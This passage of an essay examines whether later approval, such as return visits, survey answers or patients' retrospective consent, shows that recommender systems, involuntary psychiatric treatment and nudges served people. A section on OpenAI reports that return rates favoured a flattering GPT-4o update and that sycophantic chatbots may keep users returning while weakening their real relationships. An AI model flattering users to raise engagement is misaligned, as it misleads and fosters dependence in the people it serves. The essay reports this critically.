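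Feeds could still affect people's lives despite these results. Both groups were using the platform, so the tests compared two versions of it rather than use with non-use. A small average effect could also come from a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change for everyone gives the same average as a 10% change for a tenth of them. And if a new ranking leads creators to make different videos, both groups see those videos, so the tests can't detect the effect.

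Short tests can even show the opposite of the long-run effect. Facebook once removed some of its quality controls, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. The experiment measured activity, not satisfaction, but it is a reason to be careful with results from a week or two. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their 14-day test doesn't establish that users benefit in the longer run.

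Researchers outside the companies have found long-term surveys hard to run. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research project that has emailed people personalised news every day since January 2025. Its weekly survey sometimes asks about one newsletter and sometimes about the past week, but very few readers fill it in. Higley and colleagues found "little to no published research" on how people's experience of recommender systems develops over time.

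Asking about months of use also makes the other problems worse. The feed has longer to shape people's tastes, and dissatisfied users have longer to leave. Those who remain have to judge the whole period from memory, which can give too much weight to its best, worst and latest moments. Cunningham and colleagues say there is little public information about using user-level surveys to steer ranking towards long-term outcomes.

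## Return visits as a measure of satisfaction

A platform can also gauge users' satisfaction over months of use without asking them, by counting who comes back. Retention is the share of users who return within a set period, usually a day or a week. Someone who is tired of an app can stop opening it, so a return visit looks like approval from a person who has had time to think. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention their "north star", reasoning that satisfied members should stay.

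Retention avoids some of the problems with surveys, because it covers every user and falls when people leave.

However, a platform can change the people who decide whether to come back. It can raise retention by showing better videos or by getting people into the habit of checking the app, so it can produce more return visits without making people more satisfied.

### Rewarding a quick return

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first short-video systems to train directly on return visits. The system runs at Kuaishou. Each time a user asks for more videos, separate models predict how the user would respond to each candidate, for example whether they would like it or watch it for a long time. The system chooses how much weight to give each of eight such predictions, then shows the six videos with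 the highest weighted totals.

This continues until the user leaves, and the system's score then depends on how long they stay away. If $T_i$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next one, the system tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-1} T_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, so each gap counts 5% less than the one before. Shortening only the next gap by an hour counts as one hour, while shortening every gap from now on by an hour counts as 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 hours. The system can gain much more from a lasting change in how often someone opens the app than from one good evening of videos. The score is the same whether the person has come to trust the app or can't stop using it.

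The signal is late, and it is also noisy because news events and weekends affect when people open an app, regardless of what they watched last time. Cai and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing each actual gap between visits by a predicted one. If the predicted gap is ten hours and the user returns in five, the ratio is 0.5, the same as for a user who returns in twenty hours instead of the predicted forty. They cap the ratio at 3, so a year's absence counts no more than one three times as long as predicted.

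Dividing by the prediction may also weaken the incentive to build habits. Once someone opens the app every hour, a good model will predict a return within the hour, so a quick return will no longer earn much credit.

The researchers train separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users would otherwise dominate training. They also add an immediate reward for watch time, likes, comments and similar responses, so that the system can learn before the user returns. In the live system, this reward had the same weight as the return-time reward, so the system was still learning directly to keep people watching.

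Cai and colleagues compared their method with an automated search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days with their method, users opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by only 0.053%. The method seems to have affected how often people opened the app more than whether they came back the next day.

Later gains at Kuaishou are just as small. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.021% rise in weekly retention and describes even 0.02% as highly significant at this scale. For an app with 400 million daily users, 0.02% is 80,000 people. In a seven-day test, *SWIM* (2026) raised a measure of retention over the following week by 0.048% and time in the app by 0.351%. Kuaishou's users average more than two hours a day in the app, so the increase in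 time is about 25 seconds a day per user. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for Kuaishou's video search, uses Cai and colleagues' method as a baseline and tests retention partly with a simulator that predicts who will return the next day.

### Netflix's proxy rewards

A subscription service has to wait even longer. A member might watch thirty titles between monthly payments, and the service can't tell from the next payment which of them made the subscription seem worthwhile. Pan and colleagues consider it impractical to optimise for retention alone. They instead train Netflix's recommender on a proxy reward calculated from what a member does with each recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up.

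Rewarding plays alone would favour clickbait, so the proxy has to include what members do afterwards, which can also take time to learn. A member might try a series for a few minutes and take weeks to finish it, and many never rate what they watch. If Netflix waited for all of this information, the recommender would be out of date and especially bad at suggesting new titles. So another model predicts the missing responses, and Netflix trains the recommender on a mixture of real and predicted ones.

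To improve the proxy, Netflix's engineers change the reward, retrain the recommender and run an A/B test. Sometimes a new model scores higher on the proxy but does no better, or even worse, in the live test. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the proxy doesn't match long-term satisfaction well enough, and adjust it. Netflix also checks the short-term metrics it uses to judge such tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes comparing a new metric with the old one on 123 past tests, using the company's main long-term metric as the standard.

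This process makes the proxy better at predicting the long-term measure, but it can't correct a mismatch between that measure and satisfaction. If some members stay because they forget to cancel, a proxy that gets better at predicting who stays will also get better at predicting who forgets to cancel.

An experiment at Netflix shows how use can grow without recommendations becoming better on average. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared a recommender that was updated for 60 days with a frozen version, among 8.5 million subscribers. Those with the updated version watched for 0.37% longer, played something on 0.21% more days and gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total.

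But the *share* of titles that received a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. Other measures of how well titles suited people didn't change. Aridor and colleagues suspect that the better recommendations led people to play extra titles that they liked a little less. The extra day of viewing looks the same whether someone who would otherwise have watched nothing was pleased to find a fairly good film or would have preferred an early night.

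### What return visits correct

Watching whether people return can expose tricks that work only for a while. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to combine them with watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but retention later rose. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collect more cases of this kind, from a workshop with 26 experts and from public evidence:

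| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent up after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users came back less often |

Bing's experiment shows why a company might measure satisfaction by return visits rather than activity. Someone who has to search four times for a train timetable is very active but less likely to use the same search engine tomorrow.

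*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem, in which people keep watching something after realising they don't want it. An ordinary recommender would often count this viewing as interest. When the researchers had a video platform treat it differently, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%, which is large compared with the gains at Kuaishou.

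Sigerson and colleagues found that complete reversals like those in the table are rare, and most common when a change affects the quality of content. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. But Facebook's two-year test without its clickbait controls suggests that even two months may be too short.

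### Coming back without being satisfied

Suppose four neighbours open the same app every morning, so its retention among them is 100%, though only one of them clearly enjoys it. Ana likes the videos. Ben has opened it for years while the kettle boils and would hardly notice if it disappeared. Chloe deleted it twice last month and reinstalled it both times. Dev dislikes it, but his daughter's football club announces its matches nowhere else.

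Zou and colleagues warn that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. A company can also cause returns directly. Sigerson and colleagues describe Pinterest adding badges, the markers that tell people there is something new. Daily use rose by 7% at first and was still 2.5% higher later. Some people may have been glad of the reminder, but the badge could raise use without improving anything they found in the app. A workshop participant gave a cruder example of a company that judges changes by whether users are active after seven days and sends them a notification every seven days.

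Return visits are a better measure of satisfaction when we know what people came back for. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system designed to predict which items people will return to after saving them. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the number of people who clicked on a saved item again within seven days rose by 1.42%. Returning to a saved recipe is better evidence that the recipe was useful than just opening the app, but it doesn't show whether the person would rather have spent less time looking for the recipe.

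### Paying people to use their phones less

Researchers can separate some of these reasons by changing what it costs to use an app, or by letting people limit their own use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each person's phone measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

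To test for habit, the researchers offered people in a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Their earlier cut had led them to use the apps less later, even though the apps hadn't become worse for them. So return visits are partly a result of earlier visits, which a platform can encourage in many ways.

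Habits aren't necessarily bad. Someone who uses YouTube to learn the guitar might return more often because they are getting better at it. So the researchers also tested for self-control problems by letting a random group set daily time limits that took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for another three weeks. Those who expected to stick to their intended use would have had little reason to pay for a tool that blocked their own phone.

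Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 for 13%. A platform that counts daily visits would treat both groups as equally loyal.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic, with people who chose to take part, and researchers guided them through setting their limits. Short-video feeds have grown a lot since then. The exact percentages may therefore be wrong for today's users, but the experiment gives a good reason not to treat every return as approval. Courts have begun to consider the same issue, and in March 2026 the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

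People can use an app too much and still benefit from it overall. The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but cite estimates that individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion.

### Judging Facebook after four weeks away

People who use an app every day rarely find out what their lives would be like without it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated it spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. Their overall well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly 25–40% of the effect of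 interventions such as self-help therapy.

After the four weeks, the participants used Facebook much less than before, and the reduction lasted. They would also have accepted less money to go without it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that ordinary measures, which rely on what current users would pay or accept, may therefore overstate Facebook's benefits.

The lower valuation could be a correction. Someone who had expected to be lonely and bored might have found that friends still phoned. That person's judgment would be better informed than a daily user's, who can only guess at the alternative. People may also misjudge their own use at the time. The original *Digital Addiction* paper (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

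But four weeks away can change what a person wants, or make Facebook less useful to them. A member of a local gardening group might lose track of its conversations and find little reason to return. People who move abroad often miss their old friends less after a year, but few would conclude that those friendships were never worth much. The participants who had been away also knew less about current events, so the break hadn't simply made them better informed.

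In the terms of Carroll and colleagues' model, time away from a platform makes someone more like the evaluator they would have been without its influence, but it can't fully undo that influence. A person who joined Facebook at 15 and leaves it for a month at 30 still has the friends, interests and opinions that they formed partly through it.

The estimate that 31% of use comes from self-control problems also favours a person's earlier self over their later one, because it treats the amount of use people would choose in advance as the right amount. That seems sensible for Chloe, who keeps deleting the app. But people can plan too strictly, and someone who sets a ten-minute limit might later have a good reason to spend an hour talking to a friend in trouble. Relying entirely on the earlier plan would repeat the weakness of initial reward.

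Newer evidence suggests that the average gain from leaving is modest. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 brief cites a 2025 experiment in which five extra weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index of well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. In their own phone experiment, people who were paid to cut down improved by 0.09, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety. The group with time limits improved by 0.04, which could have been due to chance.

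None of these experiments provides much evidence about people like Dev, who have no alternative. When one person is paid to leave Facebook, their friends and football club stay on it. That person might miss Facebook because everyone else is still there, but prefer that they had all left together.

### Return rates at OpenAI

Companies that run chatbots use return visits too. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned "daily, weekly, or monthly", because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

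Return visits are a sensible measure of satisfaction for many tasks. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a lab result in two minutes spends little time with the chatbot but may well use it again. OpenAI has said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But a break during one conversation doesn't necessarily make someone less likely to start another the next day, so it doesn't address the problem of people returning too often.

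Return rates influenced which model OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, whether users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Return rates helped the flattering GPT-4o update stand out from the other candidates. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to use the agreeable model again, which suggests that flattery can bring people back.

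A chatbot could also bring people back by making their time with other people less satisfying. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. If someone returned to it every day for that reason, the company would see a loyal user. That person might stop visiting every day if the chatbot helped them make up with a friend.

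OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused their problems, because lonely or distressed people may have been more likely to use it heavily. But it suggests that a company trying to increase use should check who is using the product more.

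In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as its default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at responding to signs of mental illness. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

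OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. By then, according to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Many objected strongly, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. Judged by return visits, they were among OpenAI's most satisfied customers. GPT-4o may have suited some users' work or helped them through a difficult time, while others may have come to depend on a model that agreed with them too readily. Their daily visits are equally good evidence for either explanation.

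## Later approval of involuntary psychiatric treatment

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about how to interpret approval from someone they have changed. For example, a person in a psychotic episode, out of touch with reality, refuses treatment. Doctors detain and medicate them anyway, and a month later the person says the doctors were right. The treatment may have restored the person's judgment, but it may also have worn down their resistance or taught them which answers get people discharged.

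### The "thank you" theory

The psychiatrist Alan Stone saw many involuntary patients change their minds after treatment and proposed the "thank you" theory. MDedge, a medical news site, summarises it as the view that a patient's gratitude after recovering can justify having detained them. Stone's version applied only if the patient lacked the capacity to make the decision and the treatment was likely to help.

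Gerald Dworkin had suggested something similar about children in *Paternalism* (1972). He described a parent's restrictions as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that they were wise, and called this "future-oriented consent". He meant it partly as a limit on parents, who have less right to impose a rule if they can't expect the child to accept it later.

For adults, Dworkin asked instead which restrictions fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses. This argument depends on what imaginary people would accept, so it can't fail the way a parent's wager does when the child grows up and still objects.

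Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based a theory of justified paternalism toward adults on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979) quotes her conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. A person can consent before the interference or after it, and later consent includes cases where the person would agree if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Consent that comes only after the interference is called subsequent consent.

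Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent given on Friday could cancel a right the person still had the previous Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. People can take that attitude to something that is already over.

Even so, a psychiatrist who detains someone can only predict that the patient will later consent, and the patient might die before doing so. Chwang compares this psychiatrist to a surgeon who operates because someone faked the patient's consent. If we judge the surgeon by what it was reasonable to believe, we should judge the psychiatrist the same way. So it matters how often such patients later approve.

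### How many patients approve

In an early test of Stone's theory, Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital and saw 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted that hospital would help, and 15 of these had come to see it as helpful. Later studies were larger:

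| Where | When researchers asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania and Virginia | About a month after discharge | 270 of 433 voluntary and involuntary patients | Of 64 who had denied needing hospital, 52% now said they had needed it |
| One London hospital | At discharge or after a month | 94 of 115 patients who had lacked capacity | 83% approval among those who regained capacity; 41% among those who hadn't but could answer |
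| Ten European countries | After three months | 1,353 involuntary patients, two-thirds of the sample | 63% approved |
| 22 English hospitals | After a year | 396 of 1,570 involuntary patients | 40% approved |

The American study is Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. Of the 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 later said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they did need it changed their minds. If people had been answering inconsistently, about as many would have switched in each direction, so this looks like a real shift. But some of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily, and the thank-you theory is about patients who were committed. Among those whom the hospitals had committed, 61% still believed that they hadn't needed hospitalization.

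In the English study, patients rated their admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), and the researchers counted anything above 5 as approval. The 60% who didn't approve therefore include some who were neutral. A bigger problem is that only half of the 1,570 patients agreed to a first interview, and only half of those gave a second one a year later. About 160 people approved of their admission, which is a tenth of the original group. Depending on the views of those who didn't give a second interview, the true figure could be from 10% to 85%.

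The three-month figure comes from *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016). The studies in the table covered different countries and lost different people to follow-up, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that approval fades with time. Asking the same patients twice gives better evidence. In one group of 68, the share who called their admission necessary fell from 72% at first to 60% a year after discharge, and most of those who changed their minds had become more negative. The outcome of Dworkin's wager could therefore depend on when the patient is asked.

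Some later approval comes from patients who already wanted to be in hospital. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study from 2022, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be there. An approval rate alone doesn't distinguish these patients from those who changed their minds.

### Needed, grateful and fairly treated

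A patient can say that treatment was necessary without being grateful for it, and even a grateful patient can think that the staff behaved badly. Gardner and colleagues, who asked about some of these things separately, found that half of the patients who had doubted they needed hospital later thought they had needed it. But patients' views of how much others had coerced them and how fair the process had been did not change. The researchers found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, and suggest that most people are similarly ungrateful for ordeals that others force on them, even ones that do them good.

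*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a 2023 South African study, similarly found that two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been there. *Coercion in psychiatric care*, a 2010 review, cites a study in which 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said that they had been "violated as a person" during their care, so legal status is a poor guide to how patients felt about their treatment.

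Chwang uses an example to show why gratitude and consent differ. A prankster throws your bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad about the outcome and still want the prankster to pay for the bag. Similarly, a patient might be glad to be alive and still want to complain about the nurses who held them down. If consent means giving up that complaint, none of the questions in the table measures it, because a patient can answer "yes, I needed to be in hospital" without having forgiven anybody.

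Some patients accept that they needed treatment but object to how they got it. Katsakou and colleagues (2011) interviewed people with mixed feelings who thought being in hospital had prevented further harm, but that a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have done the same. "Was it justified?" is a bad question for these patients because a single answer has to cover both the treatment and the force.

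Forced medication may also make patients less likely to approve of their admission later. In the European study, 57.7% of patients who had received it approved, compared with 64.6% of those who had not. Doctors may have forced medication on the patients who objected most, so this difference doesn't prove that the medication lowered approval. Seclusion and restraint made no clear difference.

In England, patients who were more satisfied with their care in the first week were more likely to approve of their involuntary treatment a year later, while the severity of their symptoms at admission didn't predict approval. This might be because decent treatment produces approval, or because people who are inclined to trust doctors are content both times. However, patients who had been functioning better at admission were less likely to say that the treatment was justified, as one would expect if people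 could tell, to some extent, whether they had needed it.

### When the treatment produces the approval

Patients could come to approve without having recovered their judgment. Someone still on the ward may think that agreeing will get them home sooner. The London researchers tried to prevent this by stressing their independence from the clinical team, and Gardner and colleagues waited until patients were back in the community.

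A patient whose mood has lifted may also look back more kindly on everything. If that explained the later approval, the patients in Gardner and colleagues' study would also have come to remember their admission as fairer and less coercive. They didn't, and if anything their answers moved slightly the other way.

That is evidence against patients viewing everything about their admission more favorably in hindsight, but not against staff having influenced one particular belief. Staff on a psychiatric ward spend weeks explaining to patients that they are ill and need treatment, but have much less reason to persuade them that the admission was gentle. If patients had simply come to believe what staff told them, Gardner and colleagues would have found much the same result.

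John Rawls gives a purer case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Two people who are fully able to reason hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Some psychological process would convert each of them to the other's view against their wishes, and both would come to hold their new beliefs sincerely. Rawls says that we still may not convert them. If later endorsement justified one conversion, it would justify the reverse one equally well, because each person ends up endorsing the view the other used to hold.

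Carter didn't accept all later consent either. Her account includes a condition to deal with consent that the interference itself has distorted, as brainwashing does. Chwang agrees that such consent is worthless, but points out that the same is true of consent given in advance. If I brainwash you today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, your agreement doesn't permit the operation. On this view, whether consent counts depends on how it came about, and brainwashing invalidates it by bypassing the person's reasoning. Chwang leaves open exactly which other ways of producing consent invalidate it.

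The case is easy to classify when a passer-by pulls someone back from an unsafe bridge. The passer-by only grabs the walker's arm, so the walker's later thanks come from the same judgment as before, plus the knowledge that the bridge was unsafe. Psychiatric treatment is harder to classify because it is supposed to alter the mind with which the patient will later judge it.

### Approval from a recovered capacity to judge

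Unlike Rawls's believers, who could reason well before anyone interfered, a person in a severe psychotic episode may be unable to. A defender of the thank-you theory can therefore say that approval counts when treatment has restored a lost ability to judge, and that we can recognise this ability by signs other than the approval. Koenig (2012), in a thesis on paternalism, makes restoring that ability a condition of justified interference, because without it the person can't give valid consent afterwards. Evidence of restored judgment would add information that Carroll and colleagues' model lacks, since the model gives Bob and Diana the same scores.

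The London researchers tested the idea at the Maudsley Hospital in 2006 and 2007. They interviewed 200 of 350 consecutive patients and found that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. They used a standard interview to help judge four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. The test assesses how someone decides, so a person can refuse treatment and still pass. At the second interview, the researchers assessed capacity before asking patients what they thought of their doctors' decisions, so that an approving answer couldn't sway the assessment.

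Of the 94 patients they saw again, 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of these said that the doctors had made the right decisions. Among the 59 who hadn't regained it, 49 could answer the question and 20 said yes. (The 83% is easy to misread. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a 2020 review, gives it as the share of patients who regained capacity, which was in fact 37%.)

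This is the best evidence for the thank-you theory, but only 21 of the patients who regained capacity had been there involuntarily, and they are the group that matters most. Of these, 17 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them, though four also said they wished the doctors had not made some decisions.

A psychiatrist admitting a patient also doesn't know whether that patient will recover. Of the 94 patients, 29 (31%) had both regained capacity and approved within about a month, though more might have done so later. Someone who relies on the theory has to predict both whether a patient will recover and whether the patient will then approve, and the 83% covers only the second prediction.

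The reply also applies only to people who had lost the capacity to decide for themselves. In London, 85 of the 200 patients had that capacity when they arrived. English law at the time let doctors detain people because of a mental disorder and the risks it posed, whether or not they could make their own decisions. A detained patient who could is closer to one of Rawls's believers, and later thanks can't show that treatment restored a lost capacity. The reply doesn't apply to choices that change people's values without restoring a lost capacity either.

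The signs of recovery also aren't fully independent of the approval. To "appreciate" information about an illness, a patient usually has to accept that they might have it. In the 2020 review, insight, roughly the recognition that one is ill, was the best single guide to whether psychotic patients had capacity. People who accept that they were ill will also be more willing to say that they needed treatment. In the American study, 25 of the 39 doubters who believed at admission that they had a mental illness (64%) later said they had needed hospital, compared with 8 of the 23 who didn't (35%). So part of the gap between 83% and 41% in London may arise because the tests of recovery and approval overlap.

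An assessor could reduce the overlap by looking at the patient's reasons. A patient who can explain why the doctors diagnosed psychosis, describe the evidence and say why he or she finds it weak has shown a good deal of understanding, even if the patient is mistaken. An assessor could also test abilities unrelated to the dispute, such as following a tenancy agreement or giving the same account of one's finances on two consecutive days. But these tests would miss a delusion limited to one subject, which in psychosis may be the treatment itself.

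Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asked nine Danish patients with schizophrenia how they would react to meeting someone in the condition described in their own chart. The sample is too small to establish how common any view is, but the question is clever because it lets patients judge the condition without having to forgive anyone for what happened.

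Even a perfect test of capacity wouldn't show that treatment had left a patient's values unchanged. Suppose a man becomes convinced that he must give away his savings. Doctors treat him, and afterwards he reasons clearly enough to pass the test and is glad that they stopped him. If he had been careful with money for forty years, his gladness fits the values he held before he became ill. But if he had been planning the gift since he was twenty, the treatment may have removed a real conviction along with the illness.

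Rawls also requires paternalism to follow the person's settled aims and preferences when they are known. This helps somewhat, because old letters, friends and past decisions can provide evidence of those aims that the treatment didn't create. This evidence is least useful for someone who fell ill at sixteen and has no healthy adult life to compare with.

A person's most lucid opinion should not always override their other opinions. Chwang imagines a creature that has always liked wearing its red hat. It becomes lucid for five minutes, decides that the hat is demeaning, and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang isn't sure that anyone should obey. A patient who is well for one afternoon raises a milder version of this problem, so it seems reasonable to ask for a judgment that lasts.

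The most serious failure concerns patients who don't recover, and in London they were the majority. If psychiatrists trust approval from recovered patients and treat everyone else's objections as symptoms, hardly any answer can count against the psychiatrists. The unrecovered patients may also have a fair complaint, since a month of treatment hadn't restored their capacity. Other outcomes can provide a check. In *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2011) found that patients on average made only limited health and social gains in the following year. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how they would have fared at home, and a recovered patient can't know this either.

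Some philosophers would give later approval a smaller role. Gardner and colleagues quote Alan Wertheimer, who thinks that later approval from a reasonable number of patients shows that doctors may have been right not to put too much weight on the refusals, though it doesn't cancel them. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, goes further and argues that consent-based defences of overriding people's voluntary choices ultimately rest on the good that the interference does. He would have policymakers openly weigh that good against the lost liberty instead of straining to show that the person consented.

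The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* also says that interfering with an impaired decision doesn't require later consent. If the walker at the unsafe bridge condemns the rescue, it would be wrong to interfere again, but the condemnation doesn't make the first rescue wrong as long as nobody knew beforehand that the walker would object.

This suggests that later approval could guide future treatment even if it doesn't justify past treatment. Many psychiatric illnesses come back, and a patient who has recovered can write down what doctors should do next time. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. The patient's approval of the last admission then becomes advance consent to the next one, given by someone who knows what it involves. But a recovered patient must also be free to write "don't do that to me again", and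 doctors would have to take that as seriously as a request for treatment.

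## Later approval of nudges and life-changing choices

Most people whom a government steers towards a pension or a salad can already decide for themselves, so nobody can defend the steering by saying that it restored their judgment. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein still made people's own verdicts central to their defence of such steering.

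A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making one much harder to pick. Warnings, reminders and defaults (what people get if they do nothing) are all nudges. An employer that enrols all its staff in a pension but lets them opt out has nudged them to save. Thaler and Sunstein call whoever sets up a nudge a "choice architect", and think choice architects should aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

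Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a satnav. The driver picks the destination, and the device only suggests a better route. Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism, but only about the means to people's own ends.

### Wanted before, or only afterwards

The phrase "as judged by themselves" leaves open whether people should judge before the nudge or after it. Often the timing makes no difference. Sunstein describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, until his doctor starts sending him text messages. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to it, so she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Both wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

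Sunstein treats self-control problems separately, though the test works much the same way for them. In one example, Ted wishes he had never started smoking but can't quit. The government puts graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. Ted can't bear to look at them, so he stops smoking, which he had also wanted to do all along.

Judging a nudge by later approval is difficult when people had no clear preference, or when the nudge changed their preference. For example, Jonathan liked talking on the phone while he drove. Some vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He approves of the warnings, but he wouldn't have asked for them beforehand.

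Mary's case is harder still. Her default health plan is Bronze, which costs less than Silver or Gold but covers less and has a higher deductible. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. If her default had been Gold, she would have preferred Gold and had no interest in switching either.

If a choice architect asks Mary a year later, she will say she is happy, whichever default she got. Her approval therefore shows only that she doesn't mind the plan she has, not which plan she should have had. Edna's approval is more informative, because she would have been unhappy to find herself still without a pension.

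Sunstein concedes that for people like Mary there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which means looking directly at which plan would make her life go better. This could include asking how often she is ill and whether she could afford a large bill. He also suggests finding out what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. That would help when choosing a plan for many people like Mary, though the popular plan could still be wrong for her.

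Sunstein thinks the test of later approval remains useful because it rules out some nudges. When an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie meals, starts eating salad and enjoys it too. If she had hated the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. But a choice architect can also pass the test by changing what people like, which reminds Sunstein of the end of *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

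### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden thinks the phrase sounds more respectful of people's judgment than it is. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of it.

Sometimes Thaler and Sunstein mean a judgment that people really make. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him at once. They had wanted to stop even while they were eating. At other times, Thaler and Sunstein mean what people *would* choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. This standard covers many more cases, but nobody has actually made the judgment. Sugden imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and sincerely believes it is sensible. Experts may be right that Bill is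 harming his heart, but until he has a heart attack, only the experts judge that he is making a mistake.

The hypothetical version also assumes that everyone has stable, true preferences underneath their errors. Sugden and two colleagues found no good psychological basis for this. If the layout of a cafeteria affects even careful, well-informed customers, removing people's errors won't reveal what they truly want for lunch. Likewise, Mary may have no true preference between Bronze and Gold.

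Sunstein replies that he and Thaler embrace a mild paternalism and use the test to constrain it, and that they never meant the test as a defence against the charge of paternalism. He also thinks that cases like Luke's and Ted's are very common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70% said they did.

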